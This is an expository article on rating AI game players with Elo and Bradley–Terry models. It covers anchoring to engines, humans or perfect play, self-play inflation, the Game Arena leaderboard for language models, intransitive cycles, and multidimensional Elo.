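Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues call the calibration approximate and less reliable outside the range of the engine levels. For example, if a model loses every game to the weakest level, the results give only an upper limit on its rating. Even inside the range, a weakened engine may make different mistakes from a language model of similar strength, so a good score against the engine may not carry over to other opponents.

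*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 CCRL ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, alongside the 2895 that Ruoss and colleagues' network scored against humans on Lichess. The two engines were rated in the same pool, where they are 208 points apart, but the 549-point gap between Leela and the network compares ratings from different pools. Using the network's rating against bots instead would widen that gap to 1,145 points.

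Human players are a natural anchor for judging whether a program has passed human level, but few of their games against very strong programs are informative. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. That score alone implies a rating lead of 241 points, with a standard error of about 194.

Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from games against itself. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, and that after 40 days it had overtaken a stronger version called Master. Its rating reached 5185, which *truth from zero* (2017) puts more than 1,500 points above the best humans. That lead implies odds of over 5,600 to one, which no series of games with humans could have established. The figure comes from adding the leads between programs to the results of a small number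 of games with people.

### Perfect play

In a few games, the anchor can be a player that never makes a mistake. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones gave it a rating of zero. The best networks scored evenly against it over 128 games.

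Setting perfect play at a rating of 0 makes other ratings much easier to interpret. A network rated −50 should score about 43% against a perfect player. The first player can always force a win in Hex, and the agents took turns moving first, so even a perfect player would score only 50% against another. A score of 43% therefore means winning about 86% of the games in which the network moves first.

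The same rating still means different things on different board sizes. Jones found that the rating gap between random and perfect play grows with the board, so a network at −500 has covered more of that gap on a large board than on a small one. The networks' ratings relative to one another come from games among themselves, and only the top networks played MoHex. The games against MoHex fix the zero point but do not test the rest of the scale against outside opponents.

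Plomecka and colleagues note that researchers have solved two of the Game Arena's ten games. Perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, and in Four in a Row the first player can force a win. The Arena's separate ratings for these games still put the weakest model at zero. A perfect player would be a more informative anchor, though it might not have the highest rating, because it could settle for a safe draw against a weak model that a riskier player would beat.

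### Self-play inflation

Developers often measure a program's progress by having each version play the one before it and adding up the rating leads. The total can greatly overstate progress against other opponents. Suppose each new version beats its predecessor in 64% of games, a lead of 100 points, mostly by exploiting a weakness that only the predecessor has. Against other opponents, each new version gains only 20 points. After ten new versions, the total is 1,000 points, but the program has gained only 200 against other opponents.

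Luck can inflate the total as well. During AlphaGo Zero's training, a new network replaced the current best only if it won more than 55% of 400 games. An equally strong network would pass about 2% of the time, and its result would look like a gain of at least 35 points. If a project tests many networks and adds up only the successful results, these false gains accumulate.

AlphaGo's developers included its matches against the professional players Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the rating calculation because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high. They also fixed the ratings of several older Go programs at previously published values.

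Without such anchors, the published rating of Leela Zero, an open-source Go project modelled on AlphaGo Zero, had passed 12,000 by July 2018. That month, chut (2018) asked in *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?* how this compared with AlphaGo Master's 4,700. According to a reply, Leela Zero's rating started at zero for random play and rose through games between its own versions, while AlphaGo's scale was tied to human level. By the time of another forum thread, *How strong is leela zero actually?*, the rating had reached 15,000, and one player guessed that the program was about as strong as AlphaGo Master. These are only users' estimates, but 15,000 cannot be right on AlphaGo's scale, where a 10,000-point lead over AlphaGo Zero would mean odds of 10²⁵ to one.

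Leela Chess Zero ran into a related problem in 2018. MathAndreas (2018), who followed the project closely, called its self-play ratings confusing and nearly useless because the project compared each new network with the last one even if the new one was no better. MathAndreas preferred Leela Zero's ratings because a new network had to win 55% of its games against the previous best before replacing it. That requirement makes later networks likely to be stronger, but it doesn't ensure that the ratings correctly measure how much stronger they are.

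The tournament of Ruoss and colleagues gives a more direct comparison, since three of its eleven agents were versions of Leela Chess Zero. Adding search to Leela's policy network raised its rating by 566 points in the tournament but by 396 against Lichess bots, which fits the idea that games among related agents exaggerate gains. But they don't always do so, since Stockfish gained 224 points in the tournament and 227 on Lichess from searching the whole position at once. Detecting the exaggeration requires games against unrelated opponents.

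### From one game to several

A good rating in one game does not guarantee a good rating in another. The table shows how five models ranked in the first three Game Arena competitions, according to the February 2026 results of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues.

| | Chess, of 11 | Poker, of 10 | Werewolf, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 2 | 6 | 2 |
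| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Kelly describes chess as a test of reasoning, Werewolf as a test of social deduction and poker as a test of risk management. Gemini 3 Pro's poker results suggest that it plays cautiously, which a chess rating could not have revealed. It gave up its compulsory bet in 44% of hands when the opponent raised, more than any other model, and raised back in only 6%, less than any other. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say this caution probably contributed substantially to its losses.

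Even a rating for a single game mixes several abilities. In the Arena's chess games, the harness does not list the legal moves, and a model loses if it fails to name a legal move within four attempts. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five retries per game and often more than ten. Their low ratings therefore partly reflect trouble keeping track of the board, which is a separate ability from choosing well among legal moves.

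*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* models timeouts and repeated invalid moves separately from wins, draws and losses. It estimates skills from about 38,000 matches in 30 games, played by 57 models as well as humans, and uses them to predict performance on other tasks, such as mathematical problems. A high rating in one game may come from skills that are useful only in that game, so a claim about general ability needs successful predictions of this kind.

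### The unified leaderboard

Gemini 4 Carbon leads the 39 models on the Game Arena's unified leaderboard with 424.1 points, although Plomecka and colleagues rated it in only nine of the ten games. It ranks first in six of those games, second in two, and last of all 39 models in Dots and Boxes, where players draw lines on a grid to complete squares. A model's rank can therefore depend on which games are tested.

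The missing game is poker, whose public data ended on October 8. None of the top three models has a poker rating. Plomecka and colleagues checked the effect of incomplete records by ranking only the 26 models that had played all ten games, and 5 of the 325 pairs of models changed order. This supports the ranking of those 26 but doesn't show how well Carbon plays poker. The missing poker results could matter, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is seventh in chess and 27th of 28 in poker.

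The leaderboard also gives every game equal weight, which is one of several reasonable choices. Five of the ten games are board games in which both players see everything, so half the weight goes to fairly similar tests. Plomecka and colleagues compared the ranking with six alternatives.

| Alternative rule | Pairs that change order, of 741 | Largest change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each pair of models | 22 | 4 |
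| Equal weight for each category of game | 30 | 4 |
| Average predicted win rate across games | 22 | 3 |
| Average actual win rate across games | 31 | 4 |
| Average rank across games | 23 | 4 |
| Equal weight for each recorded result | 20 | 5 |

The same four models take the top four places under every rule except equal weight for categories, which moves GPT-5.5 into fourth place and GPT-6 Astra into fifth. The same four also stay on top when any single game is left out, although about 10 to 26 pairs of lower-ranked models change order. But all these rankings use results from the same suite, and a different set of ten games could produce a different order.

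### Equal ratings, different strengths

In the leaderboard's first release, Claude Opus 5 had 247.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243.3, which predicts a nearly even match. Their November ratings in individual games and their head-to-head results look very different.

| | Opus 5 rating | Sol rating | Opus 5 wins, draws, Sol wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1162 | 878 | 4–0–0 |
| Four in a Row | 678 | 345 | 8–0–2 |
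| Dots and Boxes | 579 | 436 | 28–0–8 |
| Lines of Action | 822 | 522 | 14–1–3 |
| Chess | 693 | 1134 | 0–0–8 |
| Dark Hex | 315 | 316 | 25–0–15 |
| Coin Game | 406 | 416 | 7–26–7 |
| Bargaining | 152 | 218 | 2–12–8 |
| Poker | 375 | 417 | 82–0–118 |

Opus 5 won 54 of 68 games across the first four board games but lost all eight in chess. Sol did better in poker and bargaining. Plomecka and colleagues found that Opus 5 produced 1.7 to 2.9 times as much reasoning text per turn as Sol in those four board games, and Sol produced more than twice as much as Opus 5 in poker and bargaining. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from how much each model reasons in each game. But in the Coin Game, a team game of collecting coins, Opus 5 produced three times as much reasoning text as Sol, and the two finished level.

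Calling the two models evenly matched describes their average strength fairly well but predicts most of the individual games poorly. Someone choosing between them for a particular task would need the separate ratings.

### How the choice of opponents changes a rating

If an agent's strength differs between games, its combined rating also depends on how many results it has in each. Suppose a model wins 90% of its games at chess and 50% at poker, against opponents whose ratings are all fixed at zero. With 20 results in each game, it scores 28 out of 40, or 70%, and a single rating fitted to all the results is 147. If the evaluators instead stop the chess games after two results because the winner is already clear, the expected score becomes 11.8 out of 22, or 54%, and the rating falls to 25, even though the model plays both games as well as before.

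If the model were equally strong in both games, fewer chess results would only make its rating less precise. But the strength of the Game Arena's models varies widely from game to game. According to Plomecka and colleagues, the average gap between a model and an opponent is 235 points in an individual game but 92 on the unified scale. Giving each game the same total weight does not solve the problem, because that weight covers all models' results together, and chess still makes up little of the record of a model that plays few games of it.

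The adaptive scheduler creates this kind of imbalance because it stops lopsided pairings early to save games. Plomecka and colleagues measured the effect by removing each model and adding it back in a simulation that drew its results from its ratings in the individual games. The top three models ended 61 to 71 points below their ratings from the full data. GPT-6.1 Sol ended 14 points below, and GPT-5.6 Luna, from the lower part of the table, 22 points above. Across all 39 models, the new rating was roughly 0.76 times the old one plus 44, so ratings far from about 183 points moved towards that value.

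The simulation and the real leaderboard differed in the number of games between unevenly matched models. For pairings at least 400 points apart, the simulated scheduler almost always stopped after two games, while the real one had played 6.9 on average. Luck did not cause the difference in ratings, since no model's final rating moved by more than 2.5 points when the researchers replaced the random results with expected scores. When they gave the simulation the games from the real leaderboard, it reproduced the published ratings exactly.

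The shift is several times larger than the top models' published margins of error, which are about 8 points. It could also change the ranking. A newcomer as strong as Gemini 4 Carbon might enter with about 360 points, level with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2, which are rated more than 60 points below Carbon. The full-data ratings are also affected, since they depend on the games that the real scheduler chose. Rating each game separately and then averaging the predicted win rates should reduce the effect, because a single rating would no longer have to fit both lopsided results in one game and close results in another.

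A rating can also change while the agent stays the same. GPT-5.5 led the first release with 310.6 points, then fell 27 points to 283.6 in November with the same weights and harness. GPT-5.4 mini, also unchanged, rose by 19. A change of anchor would move both ratings equally, so it cannot explain why the gap between them shrank from 248 points to 202. The pool had changed between the two releases, but Plomecka and colleagues do not say why GPT-5.5 fell. GPT-5.5's 95% intervals, 302 to 319 in the first release and 277 to 290 in November, do not overlap because they account for luck in the games but not for a change in the pool.

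## Cycles and other patterns that one number cannot represent

A rating that combines several games depends on the schedule because a model can be strong in one game and weak in another. A rating for a single game can also depend on the schedule if the log-odds between agents are not additive, even when the agents don't change and the number of results is unlimited. Cycles are the best-known cause, but a one-number rating can also fail in a pool without cycles.

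### A best agent ranked second

Bertrand and colleagues describe a family of three-agent pools in which A beats each of B and C with probability γ, and B beats C with probability δ. Both probabilities are above one half, so the right order is always A, B, C. The pool in the first section belongs to this family, with γ = 0.55 and δ = 0.95.

A does equally well against B and C, so additivity would require those two to be evenly matched. Every pool in the family with δ above 0.5 is therefore transitive but not additive.

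When every pair plays equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks agents by their total scores. With one game per pair, the expected totals are

A: 2γ

B: (1 − γ) + δ

C: (1 − γ) + (1 − δ).

B therefore ranks first whenever (1 − γ) + δ is greater than 2γ, which simplifies to

3γ < 1 + δ.

With γ = 0.55 and δ = 0.95, the left side is 1.65 and the right side is 1.95, so B ranks first. The totals are 1.10 for A, 1.40 for B and 0.50 for C, and the fitted ratings are 155, 231 and 0.

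| | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 39% |
| A against C | 55% | 71% |
| B against C | 95% | 79% |

The predictions give every agent the right total, as a Bradley–Terry fit always does, but each of the three pairings is off by 16 points. In one of them, the fit favours B over an agent that usually beats it.

The ranking fails for one sixth of all combinations of γ and δ between 0.5 and 1. If B always beats C, A can win almost two thirds of its games against each opponent and still rank second.

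A stronger form of transitivity rules this out. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, call a pool strongly transitive if a higher-ranked agent does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. The pool in the example is not strongly transitive because B does much better than A against C. They prove that if a pool is strongly transitive and all pairs play equally often, ratings fitted to enough games rank everyone correctly, even if the results are not additive.

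### How the schedule can decide the ranking

If pairs play unequal numbers of games, the same three agents can get very different ratings. The table shows the ratings fitted to unlimited games, so luck causes none of the differences.

| Pairs that play | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 546 | 512 | 0 |
| A–C and B–C | 35 | 512 | 0 |
| A–B and A–C | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| All three equally | 155 | 231 | 0 |

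In the first three rows, the fit reproduces both observed pairings exactly and predicts the missing one from additivity. Each of these records looks consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, so an evaluator could not tell from the record that the prediction for the missing pairing is badly wrong.

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that any pool that is not additive has at least two schedules that lead to different final ratings. Their proof uses schedules like those in the first three rows, in which exactly one chain of opponents connects any two agents. The rating gap between two agents is then the sum of the log-odds along the chain, and a different chain can give a different sum. Although the paper's title mentions only intransitivity, the theorem also covers non-additive pools without cycles.

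The paper also shows that Elo has exactly one set of ratings with an expected change of zero, as long as the win probabilities and the schedule stay fixed and the schedule connects the whole pool. These ratings are the maximum-likelihood fit, and they depend on who plays whom as well as on how well the agents play. Each agent's rating tends to move toward its value in this set but keeps fluctuating around it from game to game. The researchers could not establish the exact long-run distribution of the ratings.

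Even with strong transitivity, an uneven schedule can make ratings rank players in the wrong order. Tang and colleagues give an example with five players in which player 2 beats player 3 in 60% of games and does at least as well as player 3 against everyone else. Only four of the ten possible pairs play. Player 2's rating depends on winning 70% of games against player 4, and player 3's depends on winning 99% against player 5. Players 4 and 5 are about level, so the fit puts player 3 about 644 Elo points above player 2. With 10,000 simulated games, the bootstrap intervals for these two ratings were hundreds of points apart, so the wrong order looked well established.

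### Pure cycles and mixed pools

In the three-agent example, A–B–C is a correct ranking that another method could find. But in a cycle, like the earlier one where each agent beats the next in 70% of games, no ranking is correct. A balanced fit rates all three agents equally, and more games only make the estimates of those equal ratings more precise.

Most pools contain both differences in skill and cycles. Suppose a fourth agent, D, beats each of these three in 90% of games. A balanced fit then puts D 382 points above the others, which remain tied. These ratings match D's three pairings exactly but are wrong for the other three. A single number can therefore predict the top agent's results well and still fail to predict games among the agents below it.

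One way to measure how far three agents are from additivity is to add up their log-odds in a circle: A over B, B over C and C over A. If the results are additive, the sum is zero. For the 70% cycle it is 3 × 0.847, or 2.54. For the transitive example it is 0.20 + 2.94 − 0.20, or 2.94. The transitive example is further from additivity than the cycle, so rejecting the Bradley–Terry model does not show that a cycle exists. Three agents form a cycle only if all three log-odds have the same sign.

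### Three Go programs

Balduzzi and colleagues found an apparent cycle in the published results for AlphaGo. It involves the commercial Go program Zen and two reduced versions of AlphaGo, one of which relied on its value network (which estimates who is winning) and the other on its policy network (which proposes moves).

| | Actual win rate | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
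| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The 60% result is the weakest link, since a cycle needs Zen to be the better player in that pairing. Two equal programs would produce a result at least that good for Zen 38% of the time in ten games and 10% of the time in fifty. The developers' tables also cover other programs, and the more triples one examines, the more likely it is that one will look circular by chance. The results are good evidence that Elo did not fit these programs, but weaker evidence of a real cycle. (Researchers have since created a clearer one by training a program to attack a strong Go program.)

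### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that cycles are most common at middling levels of skill. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends. Height represents strength, and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat each other in cycles.

The argument for this shape starts from what makes a game interesting to people. Players want practice to help them win, so stronger strategies must generally beat weaker ones. They also want a variety of styles, so players of similar strength can have good and bad match-ups. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that this variety shrinks near the top, because the best players have fewer weaknesses for a particular style to exploit. It also shrinks at the bottom, because few strategies lose to all the others.

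"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves one part of this picture, that very long cycles exist in many games. Suppose two Go players each send the other a number by where they place their first stones. They then look up the pair of numbers in a shared table that lists the winner for each pair, and both play to bring about that result. If each player can send n bits while both results are still possible, there are about 2ⁿ such strategies, one for each number. Since the table can contain any pattern of results, it can arrange all of these strategies in a single cycle.

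Even in noughts and crosses, players can exchange 5.58 bits of information, enough for any pattern of results among 47 strategies. In Go, they can exchange at least 1,000 bits using only half the board, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In ten-minute games of StarCraft or Dota, they can exchange at least 36,000 bits.

But nobody would enter these strategies in a tournament, because they lose on purpose whenever the table specifies a loss and would be weak against an ordinary opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to play them and that the theorem does not prove the spinning-top shape. The theorem shows that cycles exist somewhere in the game, but not that they become rarer near the top. It also covers all possible strategies, while a leaderboard contains a few dozen agents, all built to win.

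Their evidence for the spinning-top shape comes from experiments with nine games, and they report finding it in all nine. For each game, they repeatedly compute a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game, set aside the strategies it uses as one cluster, and continue with the rest. A large cluster suggests many strategies that counter one another. According to *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021), most of the strategies came from search programs run at different depths, and the StarCraft strategies came from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar. The results therefore describe particular families of programs, which may not play like people or language models.

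### Human chess and xiangqi

Sanjaya and colleagues looked for the same shape in human chess. They used databases of more than a billion games and sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month, starting in 2013. They also used 2019 games from the Free Internet Chess Server.

Most pairs of players never meet, so the study treats each group of players with similar ratings as one player. It averages the results between each pair of groups, weighting both colours equally, and records a win for the group with the better average. It then measures the sizes of the equilibrium clusters and counts cycles of three groups. In every year, both measures peak at ratings of about 1300 to 1700 and fall on either side. *JiangJun* (2023), which applies the same two measures to human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess), also reports a spinning-top shape.

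The method could have produced much of the chess result. When two groups had no recorded games with a given assignment of colours, the researchers filled the gap with the score Elo predicts, and Elo predictions can never form a cycle. Gaps are most likely at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players. The count of cycles would therefore tend to be highest where there are the most players, which is also in the 1300–1700 range.

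Luck can create cycles there too. Groups with almost the same rating should score close to 50% against each other, and any average above 50% counts as a win. If three groups are exactly equal and luck decides each pairing, their results form a cycle a quarter of the time.

The grouping can also hide real cycles. A 1500-rated group contains both attacking and defensive players, so one style's advantage over another may cancel out in the average. The study shows that its measures form a spinning top, but it therefore provides little evidence about how often individual chess players beat each other in cycles. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that players get stuck between 1300 and 1700 because they meet so many counter-strategies there. The match between the two peaks is weak evidence for this, since the number of players affects both.

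### Language models playing Werewolf

The Game Arena's Werewolf tournament is a better test because it had 31,472 games among only eight models. For every pair of models, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted how often each had a better result than the other in the same game, and treated the one with the higher count as the winner of the pair. They then looked for cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

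The tournament's results contained no cycles among the eight models. Each model beat every model ranked below it, from Gemini 3 Pro Preview in first place and Gemini 3 Flash Preview in second down to GPT-5 mini, which lost to all the others. Elo ratings, two voting methods based on the pairwise results, and the tournament's own game-theoretic rating all gave the same order.

The researchers also drew bootstrap samples from the recorded games. Samples of the original size averaged 0.047 cycles, so at most about one in twenty had any. Samples of 1,000 games averaged 2.048 cycles. Since the full record has no cycles, the cycles in the smaller samples come from sampling error.

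One wrong result can create a false cycle. Suppose the true order, from strongest to weakest, is A, B, C. If luck reverses the result between A and C, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Reversing the result between A and B instead gives the order B, A, C, which is wrong but still transitive. A pool of eight models contains 56 sets of three in which a false cycle could appear, so an evaluator who finds a cycle should check whether it persists under resampling.

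The full record of Werewolf results has no cycles, but that does not make the results additive. It also applies only to averages over all roles, so models could still beat each other in cycles in one particular role. The researchers also ranked the 28 possible pairs of models as teammates, but nearly half of the comparisons between these pairs had no data. The top three pairs tied on one measure, and the analysis could not establish a clear order.

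### Chips or matches in poker

GPT-5 mini came last in the Game Arena's poker tournament, losing 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands, or almost a full starting stack per match. Yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which lost only 15.2 big blinds per 100 hands overall, and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which made a small profit.

This could happen because counting matches ignores the size of each win. If a player wins 65 matches by 50 big blinds each and loses 35 by 200 each, it loses an average of 37.5 big blinds per match.

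But the chip total and the 65% also cover different opponents. GPT-5 mini lost to all seven non-Gemini models, and it lost 90% of its matches against Grok 4. If it had broken even in chips against both Gemini models, it would have lost an average of about 122 big blinds per match to the other seven. It may therefore have beaten Gemini 3 Pro in chips as well as in matches, and come last only because it lost so many chips to the other seven.

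GPT-5 mini beat some higher-placed models, but those wins alone do not make a cycle. GPT-5.2 and o3 cannot be part of one, because GPT-5.2 won every pairing and o3 lost only to GPT-5.2. Any cycle through GPT-5 mini would have to continue through a Gemini model, because GPT-5 mini beat no other opponents. A Gemini model would then have to beat Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2 or one of the two Claude models, all of which beat GPT-5 mini. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues mention no such result in their discussion and include no search for cycles like the one for Werewolf, so they do not establish that poker has a cycle.

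The choice of measure changes the ranking, however. Grok 4 was third in chips, with a profit of 27.1 big blinds per 100 hands, but it won only three of its nine pairings. GPT-5.2 won nine, o3 won seven and tied one, and GPT-5 mini won two. This leaves about 23 wins for the other six models, or almost four each, so at least one of them would rank above Grok 4 by pairings won. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute Grok 4's chip total to its large margins against the opponents it beat.

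Chips are the natural measure for a model that has to make money at poker. The unified leaderboard of November 2026 uses match results, which are less sensitive to a few enormous pots. A chip total also cannot show a cycle, because it gives each model a single number, and numbers can always be ranked.

### How well Elo predicts when its model is wrong

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets, most of them records of human play. They split each dataset in half at random, fitted ratings to one half, and checked whether adding those ratings as extra information improved a Bradley–Terry fit to the other half. If the model were correct, the added ratings would improve the fit only by chance. For two datasets they used a different kind of extra information with the same logic. They rejected the model on all eight.

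Rejection alone does not show how large the errors are. Some of the datasets contain millions of games, so the test can detect small deviations. Changes in skill can also cause a rejection, and Tang and colleagues found signs of such changes. They did not test for cycles directly because most pairs of players never met.

They then compared how well different rating systems predicted each game from the games before it. The table uses the same logarithmic score as the football forecasts described earlier. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.693. The model with several numbers per player can represent cycles. The last method in the table uses only the two players' previous results against each other.

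| | Games per player | Elo | TrueSkill | Several numbers | Pair's own record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.604 | 0.600 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.637 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.631 | 0.639 | – |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.676 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
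| Chatbot votes | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

Elo did better than the more flexible model, which uses several numbers, in StarCraft, renju (a board game), tennis and Scrabble. Tang and colleagues also count chess and Go as successes for simple ratings. That is true of TrueSkill, but plain Elo did worse than the more flexible model in Go and performed almost the same in chess.

A one-number rating can predict results better than a model that represents cycles, mainly because data is scarce. The StarCraft record has about 22,000 players and 427,000 games, but 243 million possible pairs, so nearly all pairs have no recorded games. A one-number rating can use a player's results against anyone, and this advantage can outweigh the error from assuming additivity.

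Tang and colleagues make this precise by splitting the prediction loss into two parts. The first is the loss that remains even with the best fixed ratings, chosen in hindsight. The second, called regret, is the extra loss from learning the ratings as the games are played. They show that, with suitable step sizes, Elo's average regret per game shrinks at least as fast as √(N/T) for N players and T games, even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. But regret only compares Elo with the best fixed ratings. In a pure cycle, those ratings predict 50% for every game, and Elo has low regret because it learns to make the same useless prediction.

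With enough data, the more flexible models can predict better than Elo. The Hearthstone dataset treats 27 types of card deck as players, and some decks are designed to counter others. Compared with guessing 50%, Elo reduced prediction loss by 0.003 on this dataset, while the model with several numbers per player reduced it by 0.008. That model also predicted better than Elo on a Go dataset restricted to 480 very active players and on data from AlphaStar agents. The votes between chatbots are an exception, because the extra numbers barely improve even the best fit in hindsight, although the data are plentiful.

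Tang and colleagues put the transition at very roughly 1,000 games per player. The Game Arena's November record has 8,838 chess games for 39 models, or about 227 per model, while the Werewolf tournament has nearly 4,000. A large AI leaderboard can therefore still have too few games in each discipline for a more flexible model to be worthwhile.

This helps explain why Bertrand and colleagues judged Elo less favourably. They reported significantly better predictions from a model with more than one number per player, using tables of results from real games. Tang and colleagues object that those tables contain a result for every pair of players, while most real records are largely empty. The two findings are compatible, since the more flexible model is most likely to outperform Elo when the table is full.

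### Good predictions with the wrong order

Tang and colleagues also simulated transitive pools and counted how often each method picked the wrong favourite in a pairing. Methods that predicted better usually made fewer of these mistakes, although good average predictions do not guarantee a correct ranking. Elo, which predicted well with little data, also picked favourites well in that setting.

In the three-agent example where A beats everyone, the balanced Elo fit ranks B above A. Its average prediction loss of 0.595 is much better than the 0.693 from guessing 50% each time, but worse than the 0.525 from knowing the true probabilities. If A must be rated at least as high as B, the best Elo ratings make them equal and have a loss of 0.606. This constraint makes the predictions worse because B's lopsided results against C affect the loss more than A's narrow advantage over B.

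## Ratings with several numbers per agent

To predict results in a pool with cycles, a rating system has to represent which opponents an agent does well against, as well as how strong it is overall. To do this, it has to combine the agent's extra numbers with the opponent's. If it instead gives each agent separate ratings for, say, attack and defence and adds them up with fixed weights, the sum is itself a single number, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out, so the predictions are no different from Elo's.

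### Splitting the log-odds

Balduzzi and colleagues replace each win rate in the win matrix with its log-odds, which change sign when the two agents swap places. They then split this table into two parts. The first part consists of the rating differences rᵢ − rⱼ, where each agent's rating rᵢ is the average of its row, counting zero for the agent against itself. The second part, the cyclic remainder, is what is left after subtracting these differences from the table.

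For example, suppose A beats B at odds of 8 to 1, B beats C at 4 to 1, and C beats A at 2 to 1.

| | Win rate | Log-odds | Rating difference | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 89% | 2.08 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| B against C | 80% | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| C against A | 67% | 0.69 | −0.69 | 1.39 |

The row averages are 0.46 for A and −0.23 for both B and C, so A is 0.69, or 120 Elo points, ahead of the other two. Subtracting the differences in row averages leaves the same remainder in all three pairings, equivalent to rock-paper-scissors in which each agent beats the next 80% of the time.

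With three agents, the remainder is a third of the sum of the log-odds around the circle, the measure of departures from additivity in the previous section. If the results are additive, the remainder is zero and the row averages equal the Bradley–Terry ratings. Otherwise they can differ. In this example, a balanced Bradley–Terry fit gives ratings of about 84, 10 and 0 instead of 120, 0 and 0.

Summed over the whole table, the squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the original log-odds, so we can calculate each part's share of the total. Here the cyclic remainder accounts for 86%.

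The name "cyclic" is a little misleading, because a pool without cycles can have a large cyclic remainder. In the earlier pool, where A beats both B and C 55% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, the remainder accounts for a third of the total. The row averages put B above A, as the Bradley–Terry fit does. The split helps predict results, but its ratings can still rank a transitive pool wrongly.

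### Multidimensional Elo

Storing the remainder directly would take one number for every pair of agents. Balduzzi and colleagues' multidimensional Elo approximates it with a few coordinates per agent. In the simplest version, agent i has a rating rᵢ and a point (xᵢ, yᵢ), and

log-odds of i over j = rᵢ − rⱼ + (xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ).

The term in brackets is the product of the two points' distances from the origin and the sine of the angle from i's direction to j's. It is zero when the two agents lie in the same direction and largest when their directions are at right angles. An agent's direction acts like a playing style, and its distance from the origin determines how much that style affects its results. In the example, placing A, B and C 120 degrees apart at a distance of 1.27 makes the term 1.39 in each pairing, which reproduces all three win rates.

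Rotating all the points together leaves every prediction unchanged, so x and y don't individually represent traits such as aggression or patience. Larger pools of agents may need several pairs of coordinates to fit their results closely.

The update extends Elo's. If e is i's actual score minus its expected score, its rating changes by Ke as before, and its coordinates change by

xᵢ: +h·e·yⱼ and yᵢ: −h·e·xⱼ,

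where h is a second step size. The opponent's coordinates change by −h·e·yᵢ and +h·e·xᵢ. In Balduzzi and colleagues' code, K is 16 times h, so it takes a repeated pattern of surprising results to move the coordinates far.

If every coordinate starts at zero, they all stay there, because each update is a multiple of the opponent's coordinates. Tang and colleagues, who tested a closely related model, started from random values between 0 and 0.1. They also note that this model's prediction loss, unlike Elo's, is not convex. Small improvements can therefore stop short of the best fit, and their general guarantee for Elo does not apply.

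Balduzzi and colleagues tried the method on Zen and seven versions of AlphaGo. The table adds the method's predictions for the three programs that appeared to form a cycle in the previous section.

| | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

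Multidimensional Elo predicts the right favourite each time. Over all eight programs, the square root of the summed squared errors fell from 0.85 to 0.35. If all pairings count equally, the typical error fell from about 11 percentage points to about 5.

However, this comparison tests the models on the same win rates they were fitted to. Eight programs form only 28 pairs, and a model with two coordinates per program has 16 adjustable numbers, compared with Elo's seven. The larger model should therefore fit much more closely, even if some of the pattern in the win rates is luck.

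### The disc rating

Bertrand and colleagues leave out the separate rating and give each agent just two numbers, with

log-odds of i over j = uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ.

If every v is 1, this reduces to uᵢ − uⱼ, which is ordinary Elo. Other values of v can describe cycles, or transitive pools that are not additive.

A geometric test distinguishes the two cases. Plot each agent as a point (u, v) and stretch a rubber band around all the points. If the origin is inside the band, the predictions contain a cycle that runs through every agent. If it is outside, they are transitive. (The origin can also lie exactly on the band, but a tiny shift of the points resolves this.)

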